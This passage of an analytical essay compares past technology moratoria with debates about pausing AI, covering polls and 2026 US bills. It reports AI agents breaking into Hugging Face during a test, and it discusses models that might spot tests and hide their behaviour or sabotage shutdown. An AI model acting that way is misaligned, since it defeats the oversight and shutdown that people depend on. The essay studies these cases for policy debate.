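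The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A workshop in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines from 1979 until most experiments needed no special permission, and nobody has traced an epidemic to this research.

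The main fear therefore looks like a false alarm, though the precautions seem to have done little harm. The guidelines did delay some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to fly to a British military laboratory to find strict enough containment. A competing company, Genentech, built the gene chemically, which the guidelines did not cover, and succeeded first.

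Better evidence was probably not the only reason the restrictions were relaxed. The historian Susan Wright argued in the 1980s that scientists' and companies' interests had shaped the new consensus that the work was safe. The organisers of Asilomar had also left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years the Soviet Union was secretly beginning to use genetic engineering to make such weapons, despite having signed the treaty banning them, and a voluntary halt among scientists who published their work did nothing to prevent this.

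### The moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The NIH guidelines did not satisfy everybody. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for experiments at the third of the NIH's four containment levels, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, supported them and talked about Frankenstein and incurable diseases. After a crowded public hearing, the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on such experiments and later extended it.

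The council also set up a review board of eight residents, none of them a molecular biologist. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. The board questioned scientists from both sides for months and held a mock trial. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than the NIH required, such as monitoring whether the bacteria survived outside their containers. The council made the recommendations law in February, about seven months after the moratorium began.

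Vellucci was not a reliable judge of danger. A few months later he asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate whether recombinant DNA research was connected to reported sightings of an orange-eyed creature and a hairy nine-foot one. But his alarm led to a sober inquiry, because the council gave the board a specific question and a deadline. The biotechnology company Biogen moved to Cambridge in 1982, and the city became one of the industry's main centres. The presence of Harvard and MIT helped, and clear local rules may have helped too.

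Like the scientists at Asilomar, the board could not show that the research was safe. But it gave residents a say in which risks they would accept, and of these cases it comes closest to the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence demands. However, the board dealt with only one university laboratory, in a city of about 100,000 people.

### Gain-of-function research on viruses

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new abilities. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered viruses might start one, and flu researchers voluntarily paused this work for about a year.

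A series of laboratory accidents triggered the American government's halt. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revealed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory near Washington. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they suggested that pathogens were more likely to escape from laboratories than officials had assumed. The danger from an altered virus depends on that likelihood as well as on how bad an outbreak would be.

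In October 2014 the White House stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. The pause affected about 20 projects, but the NIH later let about half continue, including efforts to develop mice for studying MERS. The pause was to last until the government had a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. To help develop that policy, the government commissioned a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages. The assessment compared the risks of different experiments but gave no reliable estimate of how large any of them was, because nobody had good records of laboratory accidents.

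The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel would review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. Adopting a review procedure was the condition for ending the pause, and officials met it without settling how dangerous the research was. Over the next few years the panel reviewed only a handful of projects. Critics complained that its members and deliberations were secret and that it saw only the proposals funding agencies chose to refer.

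After Covid-19 emerged, some people suspected that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, which remains disputed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. He gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they missed the September deadline. The 2017 framework had let the research restart without persuading its opponents that it was safe, and after the pandemic they had enough political support to stop it again.

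### Germany's nuclear power stations

In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the operating lives of Germany's nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and the following day her government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down; an eighth was already out of service. By early June the cabinet had decided that all eight would stay closed and that the other nine would close by the end of 2022. Parliament approved the plan later that month.

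Fukushima was weak evidence about German reactors, since Germany has no comparable earthquakes or tsunamis. The government's Reactor Safety Commission examined them in May and found them fairly robust, although some of the older ones were poorly protected against a plane crash. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. Merkel, who trained as a physicist, said that a disaster in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. This was reasonable, because the disaster suggested that competent regulators could overlook something important. But her party also faced an election in Baden-Württemberg in the month of the disaster, which it lost to a coalition led by the Greens.

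The decision was less sudden than it looked, because it largely restored a phase-out plan that an earlier government had made law in 2002 and that Merkel had abandoned the previous autumn. *Out of phase* (2022), by the economist Olivier Deschenes, traces the movement against nuclear power back to the 1970s and notes that many Germans remembered the fear after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Fukushima gave that movement its opportunity. Germany's three-month moratorium became permanent, and some opponents of an AI pause cite it as a warning that an AI pause could become permanent too.

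*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that replacing the electricity from the closed reactors cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The estimate uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly data from power stations, to predict how much each station would have produced if the reactors had kept running. The paper finds that the lost electricity was replaced mainly by coal power and imports, and that most of the cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution from the extra coal burned.

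Newspapers often quote higher figures from the three economists' 2019 working paper. It put the cost at about $12 billion a year (about €11 billion at the time) and attributed more than 70 per cent of this to some 1,100 extra deaths a year. Even the top of the published range is about a quarter lower. That range can't simply be converted back into deaths, because it also depends on the monetary value assigned to a life. The working paper's figures imply roughly $8 million per death.

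WePlanet, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, gives a higher estimate, attributing more than 24,000 premature deaths to the extra coal that Germany burned. It says this is about six times the most pessimistic estimate of the death toll from Chernobyl. That comparison is wrong, because it implies a toll of about 4,000, which was the United Nations' estimate for only the most exposed groups, and some other estimates run to tens of thousands. The 24,000 figure is a statistical estimate made by applying standard health factors to the extra coal, and it also depends on how much coal the reactors would have displaced.

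Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany burned less coal afterwards. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Germany* (2021), coal's share of German electricity fell from just over 43 per cent in 2010 to about 24 per cent in 2020. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call it misleading to say that closing the reactors increased coal use and emissions. They argue that Germany cut coal and nuclear power at the same time by building renewables, and that this shows a country can give up nuclear power and still protect the climate.

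Both sides can be right, because they make different comparisons. Ramana and Delumeau compare Germany with its own past, while Jarvis and his co-authors compare it with a Germany that kept its reactors. Agora Energiewende (2021), a think tank that defends the policy, stresses that emissions from electricity did not rise, but concedes that they hardly fell before 2015 because new renewables were making up for lost nuclear power. This supports the second comparison, since much of that wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. Germany might have built less wind and solar without the phase-out, which made them more urgent, but Deschenes says the result holds even after accounting for this.

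A better defence is that the phase-out reduced the risk of a nuclear accident and the amount of radioactive waste. Jarvis and his co-authors think policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm. A rough calculation supports them. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or about €175 billion. If closing the reactors costs €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures pay for themselves only if the reactors would otherwise have an accident like Fukushima every 22 to 58 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years, with two accidents on that scale. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 725 years.

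An accident in a densely populated part of Germany might cost much more than Fukushima did, but it would have to cost at least 12 times as much to change the result. The comparison also leaves out waste, and two accidents provide little evidence for any estimate. Still, Germans seem to have accepted a larger risk to avoid a smaller one that frightened them more.

Even so, the policy was popular. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81 per cent of Germans supported it. He suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace an individual death from air pollution to a particular power station. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and gas became scarce, the government kept the last three reactors open for a few extra months. When they closed in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 per cent of Germans thought closing them was wrong. Fear about energy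 had partly displaced fear of nuclear power, but too late to reverse the policy.

The German case also suggests a correction to the inequality in the first section. The loss from halting, *D*, has to include the harm done by whatever people use instead, and that harm can be larger than the danger they were trying to avoid.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

After approving several genetically modified crops in the 1990s, the European Union approved none between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law required the pause. In June 1999, five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the Union had rules for labelling these crops and tracing them through the food supply.

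European trust in food regulators was low at the time. British ministers had assured people for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans. In May 1999, American researchers reported that pollen from maize modified to kill insects also killed monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory. Field studies published two years into the moratorium found that the caterpillars were seldom exposed to enough of this pollen to harm them.

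The halt had a clear exit condition, which governments met when the labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004. The European Union approved a type of genetically modified sweetcorn for import the next month. But farmers there still grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, a maize approved in 1998, and most of it grows in Spain. Since 2015, member governments have been able to ban cultivation in their own countries without disputing the scientific evidence, and more than half have done so in at least part of their territory.

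Labels gave shoppers a choice but did not reassure them, so meeting the condition did little to end the halt on farms. More evidence did not end it either. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded research and concluded that genetically modified plants were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The halt has therefore continued without the food-safety evidence that was supposed to justify it. Some opponents object for other reasons, such as the power of seed companies, which safety studies do not address.

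In December 2025, negotiators for the European Union's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants. The deal would exempt these plants, which are made with a newer technology, from most of the old restrictions but keep those restrictions for the genetically modified crops that people originally feared.

### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within days, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, which was strong evidence that cloning people would be dangerous. An American advisory commission recommended a legal ban on safety grounds that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to reconsider it. Congress never passed the ban, but many other countries banned human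 reproductive cloning without an expiry date.

Cloning is still dangerous. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned two macaque monkeys, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Even a safe method would probably not end the bans on human cloning, because many people think that cloning a child is wrong whatever the medical risk. Erik Hoel wanted a similar taboo on AI research. Cloning suggests that such a taboo can last for decades, though this one has been easy to maintain because few people have much to gain from a cloned child.

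Editing an embryo's genes might prevent inherited diseases. But in 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that a particular use was appropriate. More than ten years later, nobody has met either condition. The Statement on Superintelligence sets nearly the same conditions for developing superintelligence.

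Three years after the summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, and the edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The halt failed to prevent this first breach, but it discouraged others from following him. In 2019 a group of scientists that included Paul Berg, who had led the recombinant DNA halt 45 years earlier, called for replacing the open-ended halt with a formal moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country would decide for itself whether to allow particular uses.

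### Technologies that nobody pursued

The research group AI Impacts has looked for less obvious examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger began with geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*).

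*Geoengineering* means deliberately changing the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value that large countries and global organisations have passed up at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmentalists discouraged even research, so most of this restraint required no government order. The halt was never formally imposed, so no one is responsible for deciding when it should end. In 2021, the Swedish space agency's launch company cancelled a Harvard team's balloon flight over northern Sweden after environmental groups and the Saami, the region's indigenous people, objected. The flight would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles.

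In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. During the Covid-19 pandemic, advocates said such trials could bring vaccines sooner, while critics said it was wrong to infect people with a new disease that had no reliable cure. Britain started the first such trial in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Researchers gave the virus to 36 healthy young volunteers, and none became seriously ill. The group was too small to rule out rare harms, but the result suggests that caution had delayed useful research whose risks many volunteers were willing to accept.

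Nuclear power in the United States illustrates a third kind of restraint. Building a reactor has remained legal, but regulators kept adding requirements until new reactors were rarely worth the money, and the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. A list of only bans and moratoria would omit this case, though the requirements limited construction almost as much as a ban would have.

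These cases weaken the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but they are not a close match for AI. An AI company can sell its product, but nobody can charge the whole world for a cooler climate, so whoever sprayed the particles would not collect the trillions that AI Impacts counts. On the other hand, AI Impacts deliberately looks for harms that fall on others, and a loss of control over superintelligence would also kill the people who built it. If they believed this, they would have a selfish reason to stop that oil companies and geoengineers never had.

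### What these cases can show

These cases show that societies can halt valuable technologies on incomplete evidence and end some of these halts deliberately. Berg's halt and the one in Cambridge each covered a narrow set of experiments and ended within about seven months. In both, a particular group was responsible for working out precautions, and people had agreed that work could resume under those precautions before anyone had proved it safe. The gain-of-function pause had these advantages too, but it lasted three years and the dispute returned. Good exit conditions seem to help, but they don't guarantee that people will accept the result.

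A short halt can also end too easily. In October 1924, five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after exposure to the lead compound that companies had begun adding to petrol. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and in 1925 its maker suspended sales while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee examined 252 people over a few months, which was too short a time to detect slow harm. It found no good grounds for a ban and urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed in 1926, but the government did not do the follow-up research, and leaded petrol poisoned children around the world for decades.

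These examples don't establish how often halts succeed or how often fear is justified, because historians write about dramatic halts and AI Impacts collects only technologies that people resisted. Estimating those rates would also require counting the technologies that people feared but built anyway, whether or not they turned out to be harmful, and the proposed halts that never got enough support to begin. Without those cases, a list of successful halts can't be used to estimate the odds of halting AI.

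AI also differs in ways that make a halt harder. Recombinant DNA research had almost no commercial value in 1974, whereas AI companies already sell products and have investors and governments that depend on them. A seven-month delay was minor for biologists but would be more than a third of the 18 months that Gan's main scenario allows for reaching the most advanced AI. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it in hours, whereas a closed nuclear reactor stays where it is. But training a new model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so AI is not harder to control in every respect.

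The biologists could also use mice to measure how infectious the bacteria were, because bacteria do not change their behaviour when they are being tested. A capable AI system, however, might recognise a test and hide what it would do elsewhere, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. An exit condition modelled on Asilomar would therefore have to rely more on containment, at least until researchers had tests that such a system could not fool.

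| Case | Trigger | Evidence at the time | Who decided | Exit condition | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaded petrol, 1925–26** | Deaths of refinery workers | Clear for workers, poor for the public | The maker, under government pressure | A committee's report | Sales resumed and caused decades of harm |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–75** | A planned experiment with a tumour virus | Almost none | Scientists | Better knowledge or adequate containment | Work resumed under rules that the NIH later relaxed |
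| **Cambridge, 1976–77** | Harvard's planned laboratory | Little more than in 1974 | The city council | A citizens' review | Work resumed with extra safeguards |
| **Human cloning, from 1997** | Dolly the sheep | Strong evidence of medical danger | National governments | Usually none | The bans remain |
| **Modified crops in the EU, 1998–2004** | Distrust of food regulators | Weak and disputed | A group of EU governments | Labelling and tracing rules | Imports resumed, but farmers grow very little |
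| **Gain-of-function research, 2014–17** | Unrelated laboratory accidents | Poor data on how often viruses escape | The White House | A policy for reviewing proposals | Work resumed, then a new suspension in 2025 |
| **German nuclear power, from 2011** | Fukushima | Weak evidence about German reactors | Merkel's government, then parliament | A three-month deadline, then none | All reactors closed by 2023, and coal replaced much of the lost power |
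| **Edited embryos, from 2015** | A new gene-editing method | Signs of unintended edits | Scientists and national governments | Safety and broad societal consensus | One known breach, and the halt continues |

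## How public fear of AI spreads and whether governments act on it

Germany began closing reactors within a week of the Fukushima disaster. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers, and members of Congress responded with bills to shut down or ban dangerous AI systems, but the bills were still in committee in late November. Researchers have tried to explain why only some fears quickly lead to new laws.

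### Availability cascades

In a 1999 law review article, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered one explanation of how public fear spreads, which they called an *availability cascade*. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. A vivid story makes the danger seem more likely, so people repeat it, and listeners who know little about the subject treat the speakers' concern as evidence. Others hide their doubts because they don't want to look callous. As more people repeat the story and fewer dispute it, it comes to mind even more easily.

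Kuran and Sunstein's examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Alarm about the site in the late 1970s helped bring about an expensive national clean-up law, although they thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak.

When the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, its release quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another around the time they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. One reads, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Few readers can judge what such agents can do, but the line is vivid and easy to remember. Retelling can also exaggerate the details. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, writes that 1,200 agents conspired to break out and hack a site, but METR's investigation had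 found that about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack.

People also draw examples from films. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver mentions *The Terminator* and says people relate to it, though his main worry is self-driving trucks.

A cascade can make people count the same evidence several times. In the earlier example with Bayes' theorem, one scare raised the probability of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 17. Someone who hears about that scare from a senator, an essayist and a neighbour, and treats the three reports as separate scares, would raise the probability to 39 per cent.

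But some of the people who repeat a warning may have evidence of their own. Gardels describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", and how within days the company's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Both had direct knowledge of the technology. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that a cascade can draw attention to a real danger that officials have neglected. They wanted to shield regulators from sudden public pressure so that regulators could compare risks before acting.

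### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what happens after disasters. He used the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare event that causes harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. A warning shot is therefore one kind of focusing event. Such events push a problem up the political agenda and embarrass the defenders of the existing rules. Groups that had been losing the argument can then demand change.

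Birkland argues that whether a disaster leads to reform depends heavily on whether organised groups are pressing for it and have a proposal ready. Congress had argued about oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed a major law in August 1990. Hurricanes did far more damage but led to less reform, because few organised groups were pressing for better ways to prevent it.

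The AI Kill Switch Act fits this pattern. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Lieu had worked on AI policy for years, and such a detailed bill probably took longer than two days to write. Sanders had proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, months before the break-ins. The incidents gave both men a better argument for measures they already wanted.

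### The tech panic cycle

Grady and Castro argue in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* that fear of a new technology follows a predictable course. In their account, only specialists know about the technology at first, and a few critics raise the alarm. Politicians, journalists and industries that feel threatened then repeat the critics' claims until fear peaks. As people use the technology, they find that the critics exaggerated, and the critics move on to something newer. In 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage, "Rising Panic", and advised lawmakers to put off rules aimed at it until the panic had passed.

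Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for murders and suicides, and in 1927 a doctor in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1942 the American musicians' union forbade its members to make recordings. A poll found that 73 per cent of Americans wanted legal action against the union, which gradually lifted the ban in return for royalties.

The word "panic" assumes the danger is unreal, but nobody can know that a fear is excessive until they know how large the danger is. Grady and Castro build this assumption into the third stage of their cycle, when "it is clear that many fears will never materialize". A technology that turned out to be as harmful as its critics said could never complete the cycle, so it could not count against the theory. Their main cases are books, recorded sound and films, none of which could kill large numbers of people. By contrast, the alarm over leaded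 petrol in 1924 rose, peaked and faded much as the cycle predicts, but the petrol went on poisoning children for decades.

Even some of the fears they dismiss had a basis. They call musicians' fears of losing work to recordings unfounded because live shows survived, but thousands of musicians who accompanied silent films lost their jobs when films gained sound.

Their advice also amounts to pausing legislation until people calm down, so politicians would start writing rules just when voters had stopped asking for them.

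The theory makes the testable prediction that fear should fall as a technology becomes familiar. This hadn't happened with AI by October 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that Americans under 30, who tend to use AI more, were more concerned than those aged 60 or over. But Grady and Castro give no timetable, so they could reply that fear had yet to peak.

### What Americans say they want

Supporters of a moratorium, including Roussel and colleagues, cite a finding that 64 per cent of Americans want no superintelligence until someone has shown that it is safe and controllable. The figure comes from a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 American adults, which asked about "superhuman" AI, and it combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop such AI,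 and 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The first group would not support lifting a ban even if safety were demonstrated, and their opposition alone might be enough to deny the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

The institute campaigns for a prohibition and published these results at about the same time as the Statement, which is a reason to look for other polls. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding, but two of them work for the institute.

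Two polls from autumn 2026 are less closely connected to the campaign. In one, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, the headline figure was again 64 per cent, but this time it was the share of Americans who said AI was developing too fast. The other, by Quinnipiac University, offered people a choice between pausing and slowing down. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports the Quinnipiac results in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* covers a poll from 2023.

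| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute** | 2023 | Slowing AI development down or speeding it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| **Future of Life Institute** | September 29 to October 5, 2025 | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable |
| **Quinnipiac** | Around October 1, 2026 | The pace of work on powerful AI | 30% pause until someone can assess its safety, 47% slow down for the same reason, 14% keep the current pace, 5% go faster |
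| **AP-NORC** | October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Measured support for a pause depends heavily on which answers a poll offers. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that about 60 per cent of people supported the proposed six-month pause. When Quinnipiac also offered a milder option, only half as many chose a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026 people similarly preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

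This is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's result, because someone can want today's AI companies to slow down and also want nobody to build superintelligence. But a politician who proposed stopping all advanced AI development based on the 64 per cent would go further than most voters had asked.

### Support and salience

An issue's *salience* is how much weight people give it when they vote or put pressure on politicians. A voter can favour slowing AI and still choose a candidate because of food prices. Polls about AI alone can't measure salience, because respondents don't have to weigh AI against other issues.

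In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Around half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People could rate every goal as important, so the poll gives only a rough ranking of the goals and doesn't measure how important AI is to people compared with other issues.

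A government could easily pick whichever Quinnipiac result it liked. According to El Balad, 81 per cent of respondents thought safety should come before staying ahead in innovation, but 69 per cent thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China. Sanders could cite the 81 per cent, while President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down because of China, could cite the 69 per cent.

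The parties also have less to gain from an issue on which neither has an advantage. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans thought either party would handle AI better, although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's record on it. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. A Republican who wants to restrict AI therefore has many supporters in the party, but many other Republican voters don't think AI is developing too fast.

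Politicians nevertheless acted as if voters were starting to care more about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several possible presidential candidates, including Maryland governor Wes Moore, published plans for AI within a few weeks of one another. Candidates have good reason to study what voters care about, but they may also have been copying one another.

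### Whether incidents and warnings change people's views

A large majority of Americans wanted slower AI development long before the break-ins. The figure was 72 per cent in 2023, and the two cautious answers in the 2026 Quinnipiac poll added up to 77 per cent, a small change for three years that included several real incidents. The AIMS survey suggests a larger change. About half of its respondents in 2023 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 64 per cent in AP-NORC's 2026 poll. But 19 per cent of the AIMS sample were uncertain, and the AP-NORC results leave almost no room for that answer. Comparisons between different pollsters are too rough to show the effect of any one event.

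Experiments give better evidence of what causes public fear of AI. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments involving 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

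The experiments are evidence against the common complaint that talk of doomsday distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports that some sceptics hold this view. They also fear that such talk could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones, a possibility the experiments didn't test. TVW quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers centralised control of AI the greatest danger.

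Reading a headline is a poor substitute for living through an incident, and people may forget it within a week. In a better test, researchers would give some people an account of the Hugging Face break-in and others an account of an ordinary hack, then ask both groups about AI policy a month later. They could also ask whether participants would change their vote, to measure how much the issue matters to them as well as their opinion.

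### Would a warning shot change anything?

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies AI risk, argued that warning shots would probably make little difference. His example was the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people and did trillions of dollars of damage. It should have made governments much more careful about gain-of-function research, which might start another pandemic. They could have stopped this research fairly easily, because they provided much of its funding and few companies profited from it, but they had done almost nothing. AI has far more money behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract, so Soares expected governments to respond even less sensibly to an AI disaster.

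Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in 2025, five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A warning shot may therefore lead to policy only years later, once people who took it seriously come to power, which is little help if AI advances in months.

Covid-19 was an ambiguous warning about laboratories because its origin is disputed. The warning from the Hugging Face break-in was clearer, since OpenAI admitted that its models had carried it out. But no one died in the break-in, and the pandemic killed millions of people.

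People who are more hopeful about warning shots can appeal to Birkland's theory, under which an incident doesn't have to persuade everybody. It can be enough that the incident strengthens a group that already has a plan. Some evidence for this comes from Congress. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties cited the escapes of AI agents when they asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

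### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

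They wanted to be able to pause later, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, so they wanted a way to check that everyone was slowing down together.

The break-in may have helped gather signatures, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the statement. The employees were most concerned about AI systems that design their own successors, and Anthropic had already said in June that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of such work. The AI researcher David Krueger guessed that many had signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

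The statement also gives little evidence for its claims. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, examined three of them: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. It found empirical support for the first, though with much uncertainty. It judged that the other two rested more on qualitative arguments. Still, it could not rule them out and thought the government should prepare.

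### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, which include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended behaviour that caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count.

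Officials would have to respond proportionately. They might first tell the company to reduce the system's computing power or disable one ability. They would not control any switch themselves. The bill would create a power to halt individual systems, but companies could continue to develop others.

The bill would apply only to systems that were trained with more than $100 million of computing power and had earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It might therefore not cover a company's newest model in its first months, when people understood the model least.

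The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began in such a test. The bill also covers systems that companies offer to others, but at least one of the models involved was unreleased.

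Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes a different objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. The article itself raises the concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The gap in the bill's coverage partly supports that concern, though Congress could close the gap with an amendment.

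On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar introduced their bill on September 23 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

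Sanders and Casar changed an important definition in their bill in the three weeks after they announced it. Their first summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance. The later release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, covers AI that "exceeds" it across most domains. A system that only equals people no longer falls under the ban for that reason alone, which brings the bill closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The clause on systems that could disempower humanity remains.

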